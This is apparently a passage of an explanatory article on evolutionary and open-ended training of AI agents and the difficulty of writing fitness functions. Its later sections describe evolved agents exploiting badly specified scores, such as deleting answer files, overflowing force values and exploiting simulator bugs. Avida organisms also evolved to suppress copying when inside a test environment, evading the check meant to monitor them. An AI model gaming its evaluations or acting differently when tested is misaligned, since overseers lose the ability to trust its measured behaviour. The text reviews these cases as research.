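# Open-ended and evolutionary training of AI agents, and the difficulty of writing fitness functions

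## How evolutionary training works and what "open-ended" means

Evolutionary training produces AI agents by repeated selection. A computer tests a population of agents, copies the better ones with small random changes, and then tests the copies. Open-ended training has the broader aim of continually producing new tasks and new skills, with no end point set in advance, rather than improving agents at one fixed task. The two often go together because the standard example of an open-ended process is biological evolution, which produced human intelligence without anyone specifying a goal.

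Evolutionary and open-ended training both depend on some way of deciding which agents count as better. Usually a researcher writes a fitness function, a rule that scores each agent and so sets its chance of being copied. Good fitness functions have proved hard to write, and much of the field's work since 1990 consists of attempts to write better ones or do without them. It is still unclear how far those attempts have produced more capable or more robust agents.

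### The basic loop

Evolutionary training evolves a policy, the program or neural network that maps an agent's observations to its actions. *The Basics*, a chapter of the textbook *Neuroevolution* by Risi, Tang and colleagues (2025), uses the example of a robot that must fetch a ball. Training might start with 100 neural networks with random weights. Each network controls the robot for one attempt, and the fitness function measures how close the robot came to the ball. The next generation consists of the 20 best networks and 80 mutated copies of them, made by adding small random numbers to their weights. Most mutations are harmful, but a few help, and the networks that carry them become the next parents. Some versions also cross two parents, taking some weights from each.

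Keeping only the top fraction of agents, as here, tends to make the population converge quickly on one kind of solution. A less strict method is to pick a few agents at random and let the best of them reproduce, which gives an average agent a chance if the others in its group are weaker.

A fitness function differs from the reward used in ordinary reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error method behind many game-playing agents. Reinforcement learning gives the agent a reward at every step and estimates which actions earned it. The textbook's next chapter, *The Fundamentals of Neuroevolution*, explains that an evolutionary method needs only the total reward at the end of an episode, meaning one complete attempt at the task.

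The total may be a sum of step-by-step rewards. *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)* (Wang, Lehman and colleagues, 2019) evolved obstacle courses together with simulated two-legged walkers that had to cross them. At each step, a walker received 130 times the distance it had just gained, minus small penalties for tilting its body and for motor effort. A fall ended the episode and subtracted 100 points. A walker that collects 60 points and then falls therefore has a fitness of −40, and it is impossible to tell from that number which of up to 2,000 steps went wrong. Using only the total loses this detail, but it lets the method work on tasks where only the outcome is known, such as a game won or lost.

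The person writing the fitness function also decides how much luck affects the scores. On randomly generated terrain, a weak walker sometimes draws an easy course and outscores a better one. Risi and colleagues describe reducing this effect by defining fitness as the average score over 16 episodes. Walkers selected this way averaged over 300 points in 100 new trials, which counts as solving the task, while the best walker selected on single episodes scored about 220 to 230. Each evaluation required 16 times as much simulation.

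### The evolution strategies update

For each course, POET keeps one set of policy parameters, w, rather than 20 separate parents. It uses evolution strategies in the form that *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning* (Salimans, Ho and colleagues, 2017) made popular. This method treats the population as random variations around w.

1. Draw n random perturbations ε₁, …, εₙ, each number in them from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.
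2. Run an episode with each perturbed policy w + σεᵢ, where σ (the "noise") sets how far the variations spread, and record the total score E(w + σεᵢ).
3. Multiply each perturbation by its score, add up the results, and divide by nσ:

   g = (1 / nσ) × [E(w + σε₁)ε₁ + … + E(w + σεₙ)εₙ]

4. Replace w with w + αg, where α is a small learning rate.

The quantity g estimates the gradient, the direction in which the score rises fastest. The update moves w in the direction of perturbations that scored well, without differentiating the policy or the simulator.

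One parameter is enough to see it work. Let the score be E(w) = −(w − 1)², which is highest at w = 1, and start at w = 0 with noise 0.1 and the two perturbations +1 and −1. The perturbed policies are 0.1 and −0.1. They score −(0.9)² = −0.81 and −(1.1)² = −1.21. Then

g = [(−0.81)(+1) + (−1.21)(−1)] / (2 × 0.1) = 0.40 / 0.2 = 2.0

Calculus gives the same answer, because the derivative of E is −2(w − 1), which equals 2 at w = 0. With a learning rate of 0.01, w moves to 0.02 and the score improves from −1 to about −0.96.

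The first run alone would give an estimate of −8.1, which points in the wrong direction, and the second alone would give +12.1. Only their average is sensible, which is why Salimans and colleagues always evaluate a perturbation together with its mirror image. It is partly luck that the average here exactly matches the true value. A mirrored pair of size ε gives an estimate of 2ε² on this function, so other draws would miss the true value and be correct only on average.

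POET does the same thing at a larger scale, with 512 perturbations per update, a network of just under 3,000 parameters, and noise that starts at 0.1 and shrinks to 0.01. It also replaces the raw scores with their ranks before computing the sum, so that one extreme score can't dominate. If the ranks run from −0.5 for the worst run to +0.5 for the best, the example above yields 5.0 instead of 2.0, which keeps the direction of the update but no longer reflects how far apart the scores were.

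This kind of update is designed to increase whatever E measures, which can fail in three ways. A fitness function is misspecified if an agent can score highly without showing the behaviour the function's author wanted. It is deceptive if improvements in the score lead away from the best solution. It is uninformative if every policy within reach scores the same, because the two halves of each mirrored pair then cancel and g is zero.

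### Selection without a score

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) compares a written fitness function to artificial selection, in which a breeder picks parents to suit a goal, such as speed in horses. It contrasts this with natural selection inside a computer, where no rule scores the agents. Digital organisms compete for a scarce resource, such as processor time, memory or simulated food. Those that get enough live to reproduce, and the rest disappear. The only fitness in such a world is realised fitness, the number of surviving copies an agent leaves, which an observer can count only afterwards.

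In *Role Differentiation in a Coupled Resource Ecology under Multi-Level Selection* (2026), an agent produces one mutated offspring when it has kept its store of resources above a set level continuously for a set time. An agent is removed when its store drops below a minimum. Each birth uses up part of the parent's store, which delays its next offspring and keeps the population from exploding. The birth rule does not measure how well an agent grazes or trades, but an agent that does these badly will starve.

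Evolution without a score still depends on the designer's judgement. The designer chooses the thresholds, the resources needed for a birth and the supply of food. Because these choices determine which ways of life succeed, a designer can specify a world as badly as a score.

The two kinds of selection can also be combined. *Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup* (Cicala, Niklasson and colleagues, 2026) started from 524,288 random programs of 32 bytes each, written in the machine code of the Z80, a simple processor from the 1970s. The system mutates programs and sometimes runs two of them together in shared memory, but it never copies them. A program spreads only if its own instructions happen to write its bytes over the other program's. The system also applies an explicit test, computing a given polynomial correctly. Passing raises a program's chance of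 being paired with another from 0.3 to as much as 1, and brings no other reward.

Copying and problem-solving both emerged, but at first they interfered with each other. The earliest successful copiers needed all 32 bytes for copying, and as they spread they overwrote programs that could do arithmetic, so the number of solved tasks fell. It recovered once a more compact copier, built around a single instruction that moves a whole block of memory, left bytes free for the polynomial. The compact copier also won in runs without the test, because it withstands mutation better, but it took longer. The written score therefore influenced evolution only among programs that could already reproduce, since even a perfect solver was overwritten if it could not copy itself.

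### What "open-ended" means

Lehman and colleagues call natural selection open-ended, by which they mean that it has no target. This is a weak definition, since a population with no target may still settle on one efficient way of copying itself. Hughes, Dennis and colleagues proposed a stricter test in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (2024). Under their test, a system is open-ended for an observer if what it produces is both novel and learnable to that observer.

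In the formal version, a system produces a sequence of artifacts, which could be policies, obstacle courses or scientific papers. An observer studies the artifacts up to time t and then predicts a later one, artifact T. The expected error of that prediction is L(t, T).

- The sequence is novel if, for every t and every T after t, there is some still later T′ with L(t, T′) > L(t, T). An observer who stops studying at any point will always meet something harder to predict than what came before.
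- It is learnable if, for every t < t′ < T, L(t′, T) < L(t, T). Having seen more of the past always makes a given artifact easier to predict.

Hughes and colleagues use the example of a television to show that neither novelty nor learnability is enough alone. A television that switches at random between unrelated channels keeps showing something new, but the viewer can't learn from it because past viewing doesn't help predict the next channel. If the television shows only static, the viewer can learn the statistics of the static better and better, but once they are known, the only surprise left is chance, which the definition averages out.

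Like static, a board game stops being open-ended once the observer has nothing left to learn from it. Someone learning noughts and crosses by watching a strong program will find each game easier to predict than the last, until they know the best reply to every position. Go is far too large for a human to learn this completely. But to an imagined observer who already knew perfect play, no policy from AlphaZero, DeepMind's self-taught program for Go and chess, would be novel.

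Whether a system is open-ended therefore depends on the observer. AlphaZero surprises an average Go player earlier in training than it surprises an expert, and at some point its style becomes too strange for the average player to learn from. The observer also decides which features matter by choosing how to measure prediction error. For example, a student reading a laboratory's papers tries to predict the methods and ignores the font. Open-endedness also depends on the time horizon. AdA, a DeepMind agent trained across some 25 billion variants of simulated tasks, kept acquiring new abilities for about a month before novelty levelled off, so Hughes and colleagues call it open-ended over that period. They expect POET to stop producing novelty too, once its walkers can cross every terrain that its encoding of obstacles allows.

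There are some limits on calling a system open-ended by choosing a convenient observer. The error measure must be fixed beforehand, without knowledge of the system, and once the observer is fixed, the claim can be tested, for example by measuring how well people predict what comes next. The harder problem is that "always" in the second condition is very strict. Hughes and colleagues suggest a looser version in which a longer history may fail to help, as long as this is unlikely.

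*ROTATE* (2025), a method for training agents to work with unfamiliar teammates, uses the definition's two inequalities unchanged. *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI* (2025) adopts the same two conditions but places many current systems, such as language models with a lasting memory, between static and fully open-ended.

The most serious objection to the definition is that it doesn't require an agent to improve. *An Information-Theoretic Definition for Open-Ended Learning* (Zhu and Van Roy, 2026) points out that an agent can keep generating novel and learnable policies without getting better at anything. For example, a walking agent that invented ever more elaborate dance steps might meet the definition and still be unable to cross a ditch.

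Their own definition is based on the smallest amount of information about the environment that an agent needs to choose actions earning a given average reward. An environment is open-ended if some agent can make this amount, averaged over its run so far, grow in proportion to time. They apply the definition to bandits, problems in which an agent repeatedly picks an action and sees a noisy payoff. A bandit with eight actions is not open-ended, because identifying the best action takes at most three bits however long the agent plays.

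Their positive example is an endless row of switches. Turning on a switch adds an unknown amount to the payoff, drawn from a normal distribution with mean −1 and standard deviation 1, so about 84 per cent of the switches lower it. An agent can always earn more, but only by finding out which further switches are worth turning on. An agent that limits itself to the first M switches can never use more than M bits, while one that widens its range on a suitable schedule keeps improving.

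The objection seems right, and it matters for whether selection makes agents more capable. But the replacement definition is not ready for the systems that raise the question. It covers only bandits, which have no bodies, no terrain and no state that carries over between actions, and the successful agent needs somebody to supply the schedule. Novelty and learnability are still the usable definition for evolving populations in simulated worlds, and researchers who want to know whether the agents improved have to test that separately.

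## Programs that survive by copying themselves, 1990 to 2003

The most direct way to avoid writing a fitness function is to let the evolving programs copy themselves. Ray (1991) argued for this in *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life*. If the simulator copies the programs, it also needs a rule for which ones to copy, and selection is limited by what the rule's author thought of. Ray, an ecologist at the University of Delaware, built a world called Tierra in which programs copied themselves, so no such rule was needed, and he hoped that evolution in it would be open-ended.

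### Tierra

Tierra is a simulated computer with a single shared memory, the "soup", which holds 60,000 machine instructions. Each program, or "creature", occupies a block of the soup and has its own simulated processor. Only the owner of a block can write to it, but any creature can read or execute the code in it.

Ordinary machine code evolves poorly because almost any random change breaks it. Ray therefore designed a language of only 32 instructions, in which code refers to other code by pattern instead of by numerical address. A jump instruction comes with a short string of 0s and 1s, and the processor continues from the nearest place in the soup that has the complementary string, even if that place belongs to another program.

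A run goes as follows.

1. Ray places one hand-written creature of 80 instructions in the soup. It finds the patterns that mark its beginning and end, works out its own length, reserves a free block of that size and copies itself there, one instruction at a time. The copy then gets its own processor. The first copy takes 839 steps of execution and each later one takes 813.
2. A "slicer" goes round the creatures in turn and lets each one execute a few instructions.
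3. The system makes errors on purpose. It flips one bit for every 1,000 to 2,500 instructions copied, and one bit somewhere in the soup for every 10,000 executed. Instructions also give a slightly wrong result now and then.
4. When the soup is 80 per cent full, a "reaper" starts removing creatures from the top of a queue. Newborns join at the bottom. A creature moves up when it causes an error and down when it succeeds at certain difficult instructions, so faulty programs die early and the rest mostly die of age.

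A single number in the slicer, the scheduler that gives each creature its turn, largely determines whether genomes shrink or grow, much as a fitness function could. If every creature gets the same number of instructions per turn, shorter programs finish copying themselves sooner, and small creatures take over. If the turn grows in proportion to the creature's length, that advantage disappears. Under this neutral setting, genomes in Ray's long runs stayed near 80 instructions for 178 million to 1.44 billion executed instructions, then creatures of 400 to 800 instructions took over within another million or two. In one run that favoured large creatures, genomes passed 23,000 instructions.

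The most famous small creatures were parasites. In the original creature, the pattern 1100 marks the start of the copying routine and 1110 marks the creature's end. One flipped bit turns the first pattern into the second. A creature with this mutation mistakes the middle of its code for its end, measures itself as 45 instructions long, and produces a daughter that has no copying routine. The daughter can't reproduce alone, but when it calls the missing routine, the search continues into neighbouring memory. If an ordinary creature lies within range (usually 200 to 400 instructions), the daughter uses that creature's routine to copy itself. The parasite harms its host only by competing with it. Parasites typically appeared within the first few million instructions of a run.

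Some creatures of 79 instructions then evolved resistance to the parasite. When Ray placed one parasite between two of them, it multiplied a little and then died out. A parasite of 51 instructions later got past this immunity, although 14 other parasites of the same length failed when Ray tested them.

"Hyper-parasites" defended themselves more aggressively. When a parasite borrows a hyper-parasite's copying routine, the routine never returns control. Instead, it loads the hyper-parasite's location and length into the parasite's processor, which copies the hyper-parasite from then on. This drove the parasites to extinction and left a population of close relatives. Some of these evolved into creatures of 61 instructions that could reproduce only beside similar neighbours, because they passed control of their processors across the boundary between them. Cheats of 27 instructions then settled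 in the gaps between neighbours and captured the processors as control passed across.

Ray programmed none of these relationships, but the design made them possible because creatures could execute each other's code. A one-bit change to the original creature was enough for it to produce a parasite. Parasites also affected how many sizes of creature survived. In a soup with mutation switched off, the number of sizes of self-copying creature fell from 20 to 8 after 30 million instructions. With one parasite added at the start, 16 sizes remained after 35 million instructions, counting the parasite.

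### Realised fitness

Selection in Tierra acts only through realised fitness, the number of surviving copies. Ray concedes that calling creatures with more descendants fitter is nearly a tautology. The claim becomes informative only when it specifies the abilities that produce more descendants, and those abilities depend on which other creatures are present.

The 45-instruction parasite leaves no copies when it is alone. Among the original 80-instruction creatures, it persists indefinitely, in cycles. When hosts become scarce, the parasites' calls fail, and the errors move the parasites up the reaper's queue, which lets the hosts recover. Among the immune creatures, the parasite dies out. Its code is the same in all three soups, so no score computed from the code alone could predict how well it will reproduce and persist.

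Realised fitness also depends on the order and timing of good and bad conditions. Suppose two types each start with 100 individuals, and parents die after reproducing. Type A leaves 1.5 offspring per individual every generation, while type B alternates between 3 and 0.5.

| Generation | Type A | Type B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 150 | 300 |
| 2 | 225 | 150 |
| 3 | 338 | 450 |
| 4 | 506 | 225 |
| 5 | 759 | 675 |
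| 10 | 5,767 | 759 |

B has the higher arithmetic mean, 1.75 offspring against 1.5, but after ten generations A has grown about 58-fold and B only about 8-fold. Growth multiplies, so the relevant average is the geometric mean, the constant rate that would produce the same growth. For B this is the square root of 3 × 0.5, or about 1.22. B is ahead after the first and third generations, so an observer who stopped counting at either point would have wrongly picked B.

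A fitness function that averaged offspring over generations would also rank B above A, which is wrong here only because every B has its bad generation at the same time. If half of the Bs had a good generation whenever the other half had a bad one, B would multiply by 1.75 each generation, or about 269-fold in ten generations, far ahead of A. The designer of an average score therefore needs to know whether bad generations affect individuals separately or the whole population at once.

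### PolyWorld

*Computational Genetics, Physiology, Metabolism, Neural Systems, Learning, Vision, and Behavior or PolyWorld* describes a simulation Yaeger built at Apple, in which the evolving creatures have bodies and brains. They live on a flat plain where food grows at random places. Each creature sees a thin strip of coloured pixels and acts through a neural network, usually of up to about 200 neurons. The network controls seven built-in behaviours: eating, mating, fighting, moving, turning, narrowing or widening the field of view, and lighting up the front of the body. Genes set the body's size, strength and top speed, and the layout of the brain.

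An organism uses energy for everything it does, including eating, and for every neuron and connection it has. A large body can store more energy and does better in fights, but it takes more energy to move. Strength also helps in fights, but it multiplies the organism's total energy use.

Each organism has two energy stores. An attack drains only the first, its health, and the organism dies when its health reaches zero. The second store then becomes the food value of the carcass, so a killer can gain energy from a victim that was still well fed. Two organisms reproduce when they overlap and both activate their mating neuron, and each parent gives the child a share of its energy.

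PolyWorld starts with a written fitness function. Until births can sustain the population, the program may breed replacements from the highest-scoring agents. Agents score points for eating, mating, moving, living a full lifespan and dying with energy in reserve. Once the population sustains itself, the program stops using the function, and only survival and reproduction count. Some runs never needed this help, but in others the population never became self-sustaining, and Yaeger leaves those out when describing behaviour.

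Many of the self-sustaining populations were degenerate. In one early world, whose edges wrapped around, the "frenetic joggers" ran straight ahead at full speed, always trying to eat and mate. This worked because food and partners were common enough that they bumped into both.

The "indolent cannibals" hardly moved. They stayed beside their parents and offspring, mated with them, fought them, killed them and ate them. They flourished in a version of the simulation where newborns received energy without their parents losing any, so each birth added food to the colony. Yaeger then made parents supply that energy from their own stores, and the colonies appeared only occasionally, near the corners.

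Yaeger tested whether the cannibals depended on eating their young by removing the food that a dead organism leaves behind, and such colonies still evolved. Their main advantage was that a mate was always within reach, and the food from dead offspring was secondary. Correcting the accounting error therefore could not remove the reward for staying in one place.

A third type, the "edge runners", circled the edge of the world, where they met partners and the carcasses of earlier runners. When Yaeger made the edge deadly, a population of "dervishes" evolved that avoided it by spinning rapidly. None of these four strategies required eyesight.

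Other organisms sped up in response to what they saw, and some fled from attackers or fought back. In the most recent run Yaeger reports, organisms circled food and followed one another. These behaviours are the best signs of capability in PolyWorld, but the evidence for them is thin because Yaeger identified them by watching, had not yet analysed the networks behind them, and kept changing the program between runs.

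### Avida and the reward for simpler steps

Tierra and PolyWorld did not show whether selection on survival could produce a particular complicated ability that a researcher wanted. Lenski, Ofria and colleagues (2003), in *The evolutionary origin of complex features*, tested a mixed approach in Avida, a world of self-copying programs inspired by Tierra. Its grid holds 3,600 organisms, and each newborn replaces a neighbour or its parent. An organism receives processor time in proportion to the length of its genome, which removes the simple advantage of being short, and it receives extra time for performing computations.

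The computing tasks are nine logic operations on pairs of 32-bit strings. Organisms have one logical instruction, nand, which gives 0 where both inputs are 1 and 1 otherwise. They must build every other operation from it. The hardest is EQU, which gives 1 wherever the two inputs agree, so the shorter strings 1100 and 1010 would give 1001. EQU needs at least five nands. An output with even one wrong bit out of 32 gets no reward.

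The first time an organism performs an operation that needs at least n nands, the reward multiplies its processor time by 2ⁿ. The simplest operations double the time, and EQU multiplies it by 32. Because the rewards multiply, an organism that performs all nine operations gets about 33.6 million times as much time as one of the same length that performs none.

Every run began with an organism that could only copy itself. EQU evolved in 23 of 50 populations when all nine operations were rewarded, but in none of 50 when only EQU was rewarded, even though those populations tried more genomes on average (21.5 million against 12.2 million). In the terms used earlier, the EQU-only reward was uninformative because every genome within reach of the ancestor scored the same.

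Lenski and colleagues also removed the reward for each of the eight simpler operations in turn, and for every pair of them. They ran ten populations under each of the 36 resulting sets of rewards, and EQU evolved in 124 of the 360. This 34 per cent success rate was lower than the 46 per cent under full rewards, but the difference was not statistically significant. EQU evolved in at least one population under every set, so although evolution needed rewards for some simpler operations, it did not depend on any particular one or any particular pair.

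Populations also did not always reach EQU by steadily gaining rewarded functions. In one population that the researchers traced mutation by mutation, EQU appeared at the 111th change along the winning line of descent. A single mutation completed it, but the ability depended on 35 of the organism's 60 instructions. The previous mutation had destroyed the organism's ability to perform NAND and cut its fitness by more than half. When the researchers reversed that harmful mutation, EQU disappeared. In two other populations, EQU also depended on a harmful mutation just before it. A search that accepted only improvements would have discarded the organisms carrying these harmful mutations.

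Lenski and colleagues expected some readers to say that they had "stacked the deck" by rewarding simpler operations that lead to EQU. They answered that evolutionary theory requires useful intermediate stages, and that EQU's failure to evolve without rewards for them confirms this. This is a convincing answer about biology, but someone who wants to train an agent still has to know which intermediate steps to reward. The researchers knew all the one- and two-input logic operations and could rank them by difficulty beforehand. Nobody has such a list for finding food in an unfamiliar landscape, let alone for general intelligence. Encouragingly, a designer's list can still work with gaps in it.

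### Measuring whether a world keeps innovating

A long series of new genomes is not enough to show that Tierra's evolution was open-ended, as Ray described it, because most of the genomes may be useless variants about to disappear. *Measurement of Evolutionary Activity, Teleology, and Life* (Bedau and Packard, 1992) proposed a way to detect evolution from the outside, based on the idea that an innovation matters if it persists and stays in use. Later work used this method to make comparisons with life on Earth.

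*A Comparison of Evolutionary Activity in Artificial Evolving Systems* (Bedau, Snyder and colleagues, 1997) uses a version of the evolutionary activity measure in which each genotype has a counter that rises by one for every time step the genotype exists. Diversity is the number of genotypes present, total activity is the sum of their counters, and mean activity is total activity divided by diversity. If three genotypes are present and have existed for 10, 4 and 1 steps, diversity is 3, total activity is 15 and mean activity is 5.

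A useless genotype can also last a long time by luck. The researchers therefore ran a "neutral" copy of each world, in which births, deaths and mutations happened at the same rates but the individuals that reproduced or died were chosen at random. They counted persistence as a sign of adaptation only where it exceeded persistence in the neutral copy.

Bedau, Snyder and Packard (1998), in *A Classification of Long-Term Evolutionary Dynamics*, added a measure of new activity. It picks out genotypes that have just passed the age at which luck stops being the likelier explanation for their survival. They then sorted evolving systems into three classes:

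- **No adaptive activity:** after correction for luck, new activity and mean activity are both zero.
- **Bounded activity:** useful innovations keep arriving, but diversity and mean activity stay within limits.
- **Unbounded activity:** useful innovations keep arriving and diversity keeps growing.

The 1997 comparison covered two deliberately simple worlds and the fossil record. Evita is a relative of Tierra that blocks parasitism, so programs can improve only by copying themselves faster. Most of the improvement came at the start of the run, after which equally good genotypes replaced one another at random. In Bugs, agents hop between squares of food on small blocks. At least three clear improvements came in the first fifth of the run, followed by the same random drift. In the fossil record, by contrast, diversity and total activity rose faster than linearly.

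Evita lacks the interactions that made Tierra interesting, so its plateau is little evidence about Tierra. The 1998 paper partly answered this objection by testing Echo, a world by the computer scientist John Holland in which agents fight, trade and mate. Across a wide range of settings, Echo showed either no adaptive activity or only bounded activity. *An Ecolab Perspective on the Bedau Evolutionary Statistics* reports that Bedau also applied the statistics to Tierra and did not find unbounded activity. The two papers contain no measurements of PolyWorld or Avida, although the 1998 paper states a suspicion that no artificial world at the time belonged to the unbounded class.

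One defence of these worlds is that the measures are poor, because the researcher has to choose in advance what to count. A count of genotypes may miss a new kind of thing, such as a body made of many cooperating programs. Bedau and colleagues acknowledged this, but expected such an event to leave traces in the lower-level counts, and they saw none in Echo. The test may also be too easy to pass. Maley, in *Four Steps Toward Open-Ended Evolution*, built toy models that eventually achieved unbounded activity, but found their success "underwhelming".

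The comparison with fossils also has weaknesses. It pairs genotypes in a computer with whole families of species, and it treats a family's mere appearance in the fossil record as evidence of adaptation, with no random copy of the biosphere to check against. Recent fossils are also more plentiful than old ones, which exaggerates the growth in diversity. The formal definition counts diversity as unbounded only if it grows at least in proportion to time, so a world whose diversity grew forever as the square root of time would fail. These objections weaken the contrast with nature, but they don't explain the plateaus in Evita and Bugs, which the researchers also saw in copying speed and population size.

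Another defence is that the worlds were too small and too short-lived. Evita ran on a grid of 1,600 places, and the early part of a Bugs run resembles the fossil curve. Perhaps the biosphere is still in its own early phase and would level off too if it ran out of resources. The 1997 paper treats this possibility as doubtful, because adding resources to the two models did not seem to change the pattern much. That judgement rests partly on observations the paper does not report, and the paper leaves it open to further tests.

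They preferred an explanation based on what the rules of a world allow. A food block in Bugs has nine squares, so the best possible strategy visits all nine, and a larger map only adds more blocks where the same strategy works. In nature, organisms create opportunities for other organisms, as a plant does for whatever eats it. This happened to a small extent in Tierra, where each defence against parasites gave the next creature something new to exploit, but every such relationship still consisted of running or redirecting a neighbour's code. The explanation fits Evita and Bugs well, but it remained a conjecture for the biosphere because nobody had yet built a world that kept creating new ways to live, which was needed to test it.

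## Agents that exploited badly written fitness functions, 1994 to 2018

Without a scoring rule, selection favours whatever survives, so researchers who want a particular behaviour, such as walking or sorting a list, usually write a fitness function for it. Selection then depends only on the agents' scores. If several behaviours score well, the population tends to settle on one that random mutation reaches easily, which is often not the one the researcher intended.

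Watson and Ficici evolved two-wheeled robots to drive towards a light. Lehman and colleagues report that some robots got there by spinning in loops instead of steering, because far more settings of the robot's connections produce spinning than steering. Spinning worked well, and it coped better than steering with differences between individual robots. When a fitness function is misspecified, however, the easy behaviour scores well without doing the job, which AI safety researchers call reward hacking.

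Lehman and colleagues gathered such cases by asking researchers on mailing lists for first-hand accounts. They received 90 submissions and published 32 anecdotes.

### Falling creatures and somersaulting poles

In 1994 Karl Sims evolved the bodies of simulated creatures, built from connected blocks, together with the neural networks that moved their joints. For movement on land, fitness was the creature's average speed over the ground during ten simulated seconds. The creatures became tall and rigid and fell over, and some added a somersault to travel further. The score measured their speed correctly, but falling from a height is an easier way to gain speed than walking. Sims then switched off each creature's muscles and let it settle before the measurement began, so that it had no height left to fall from.

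Krcah later bred similar creatures to jump. The first fitness function was the greatest height of the creature's centre of gravity. It produced creatures about 15 cm tall that jumped about 7 cm, but occasionally a tall tower that never moved.

Krcah ruled out towers by changing the score to the greatest height reached by the block that had started closest to the ground. Some of the creatures that evolved next were extremely tall and seemed to jump nearly ten times better, but watching them showed that they were falling. Each had a few large blocks, like a head, on top of a long thin pole. It kicked the foot of the pole off the ground and fell head first, which swung the foot high into the air.

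The table applies both scores to three creatures, with invented sizes for the tower and the pole.

| Creature | Greatest height of centre of gravity | Greatest height of the block that started lowest |
|---|---|---|
| Jumper, 15 cm tall, jumps 7 cm | 14.5 cm | 7 cm |
| Motionless tower, 100 cm tall | 50 cm | 0 cm |
| Pole with a heavy head, 100 cm tall | 80 cm | up to 100 cm |

The first score rewards height that the creature had at the start. The second works only if the block that starts at the bottom stays there, as it does in a jump but not in a somersault. Scoring the height of whichever block is lowest at each moment would remove most of the pole's advantage, because its head is on the ground by the time its foot is in the air. A tall creature could still raise its score by pulling up its foot as it began to fall.

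### Incomplete and predictable tests

GenProg repairs faulty software by evolving changes to it, and its fitness function counts how many tests the changed program passes. MIT Lincoln Labs tried it on a sorting program with tests that checked only whether the output was in order. GenProg made the program always return an empty list, which passed because an empty list has nothing out of order. A human programmer would have known without a test that sorting must keep the numbers in the list.

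In other experiments, fitness depended on how closely a program's output matched the correct answers stored in text files. One evolved program deleted the files, and the scoring code then gave perfect marks to it and the rest of the population. Another project limited the processor time a program could use, and GenProg produced programs that slept forever, because a sleeping program uses no processor time.

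Specialists also leave out requirements that seem too obvious to write down. Gagné and colleagues evolved an optical system that met the formal specification and performed twice as well as earlier designs, but one of its lenses was more than 20 metres thick.

Agents can also exploit a fitness function that rewards the right behavior if the test is too predictable. Ellefsen, Mouret and Clune wanted to evolve neural networks that learned during their lifetimes which objects were food and which were poison. They changed which objects were edible every generation so that evolution couldn't build the answer into the network. But some of the best networks had almost no connections and used few of their inputs. The experiment always alternated food and poison, so a network could choose correctly by refusing the next object after a reward and eating it after a punishment. Presenting the objects in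 random order solved the problem.

### Errors in the simulator

Lehman and colleagues put simulator bugs in a separate class, in which the fitness function may describe the goal well but the simulator computes the wrong outcome. Sims's simulator calculated motion in small time steps, which became inaccurate for fast movements. Some swimming creatures twitched small body parts very quickly, which made the errors build up and pushed them through the water at impossible speeds. Feldt evolved a controller for the cable that brings an aircraft to a stop when it lands on a ship, and scored it partly on how little force the aircraft and pilot experienced. Evolved controllers applied a force so large that the number overflowed and became zero, which gave them a perfect score on that measure.

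A researcher can fix a bug in a simulator without reconsidering the goal, but only after learning that the bug exists. A team at the University of Freiburg used evolution strategies to train an agent on the Atari game Q\*bert, and the agent found a sequence of actions that kept adding points after the first level. This raised the record score from about 24,000 to nearly a million. The game's original developers had not known about the bug, even though people had played the game for decades. Agents in a hide-and-seek game later exploited physics errors too.

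Fixing an exploit can also restrict what evolves. Cheney and colleagues used a simulator that took larger time steps for creatures made of fewer cells. Tiny creatures evolved that sank into the ground between steps, and the simulator's correction pushed them back out, making them vibrate and move quickly. The fixes included a higher minimum size, which prevented the exploit but also ruled out equally small creatures that didn't use it.

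Sometimes the fitness function and the simulated physics are the same thing. Punch worked with physicists to search for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, using the physicists' energy model as the fitness function. The search put all the atoms at a single point. The physicists patched the model, but the next results violated a different physical law. The physicists then ended the collaboration.

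### Organisms that stopped copying themselves when tested

Ofria's experiment used Avida, where organisms that perform logic tasks copy themselves faster. Ofria wanted to study how organisms evolve to withstand harmful mutations, so he tried to stop them from also evolving to copy themselves faster. Whenever a mutation occurred, the system paused, measured the mutant's copying rate in a separate test environment, and deleted the mutant if it copied itself faster than its parent.

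The system deleted every mutant that copied itself quickly in a test environment. Copying rates stayed level at first and then began to rise. The test environment always supplied the same inputs, and organisms had evolved that did not copy themselves when they received those inputs. Outside the test, where the inputs varied, they copied faster than their parents. This required no intention, because the only fast mutants left were those that happened to be slow during the test.

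Ofria then gave the test the same random inputs as the main world. This helped, but rates still rose, because organisms evolved to perform the useful tasks only some of the time. A mutant that performs a task half the time has a 50 per cent chance of looking slow during the test, which happens only once per mutation. If it survives, it can benefit from the task for the rest of its life.

Ofria eventually fixed the problem by tracking copying rates along each line of descent in the main world and removing any organism that would have out-copied its ancestors. Being slow in a separate test no longer helped organisms, because Ofria now measured their speed in the world where they reproduced. This method requires continuous monitoring and a record of ancestry. It suited Ofria's problem unusually well because the unwanted property was a copying rate, which a computer can measure directly, whereas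 nobody has an equally direct measure of whether a creature is "really" jumping.

### How often it happens

The anecdotes do not show how often such failures occur, because Lehman and colleagues chose the most striking submissions and nobody counted the experiments in which nothing odd happened. They think misspecified fitness functions are probably the most common source of surprise in digital evolution, but they leave it to future work to survey how often surprises occur.

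Published successes have the opposite bias. Nelson, Barlow and Doitsidis (2009), in *Fitness functions in evolutionary robotics*, surveyed experiments that evolved robot controllers, most of them also tested on real robots. Nearly all the experiments worked, but Nelson and colleagues point out that most failed attempts probably went unpublished.

Their survey also shows that a loophole doesn't always lead to an exploit. Ziegler and Banzhaf evolved robots to drive around while avoiding obstacles. As the survey describes it, the fitness function only penalised differences in speed between the left and right wheels, so a robot standing still would have scored perfectly. Useful controllers still evolved within 160 generations and drove a real robot in a small maze.

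### Scoring outcomes instead of movements

Most of the repairs described so far were made after someone noticed an exploit. Each repair requires running evolution again, and researchers may not be able to tell from the scores alone that anything is wrong. Krcah's somersaulting poles looked like a tenfold improvement until somebody watched them. Lehman and colleagues therefore advise researchers to watch evolved behaviour regularly and to search for loopholes as an opponent would.

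Designers can also respond by specifying less about the solution. Nelson and colleagues sort fitness functions into seven types by how much the designer must already know about it.

| Type | What earns a high score | Prior knowledge needed |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Matching recorded correct responses | Very high |
| Behavioural | Moving and reacting in chosen ways | High |
| Functional incremental | A simple skill first, then harder ones | Moderate to high |
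| Tailored | Partial success, often combined with chosen movements | Moderate |
| Environmental incremental | The same task in increasingly difficult surroundings | Moderate |
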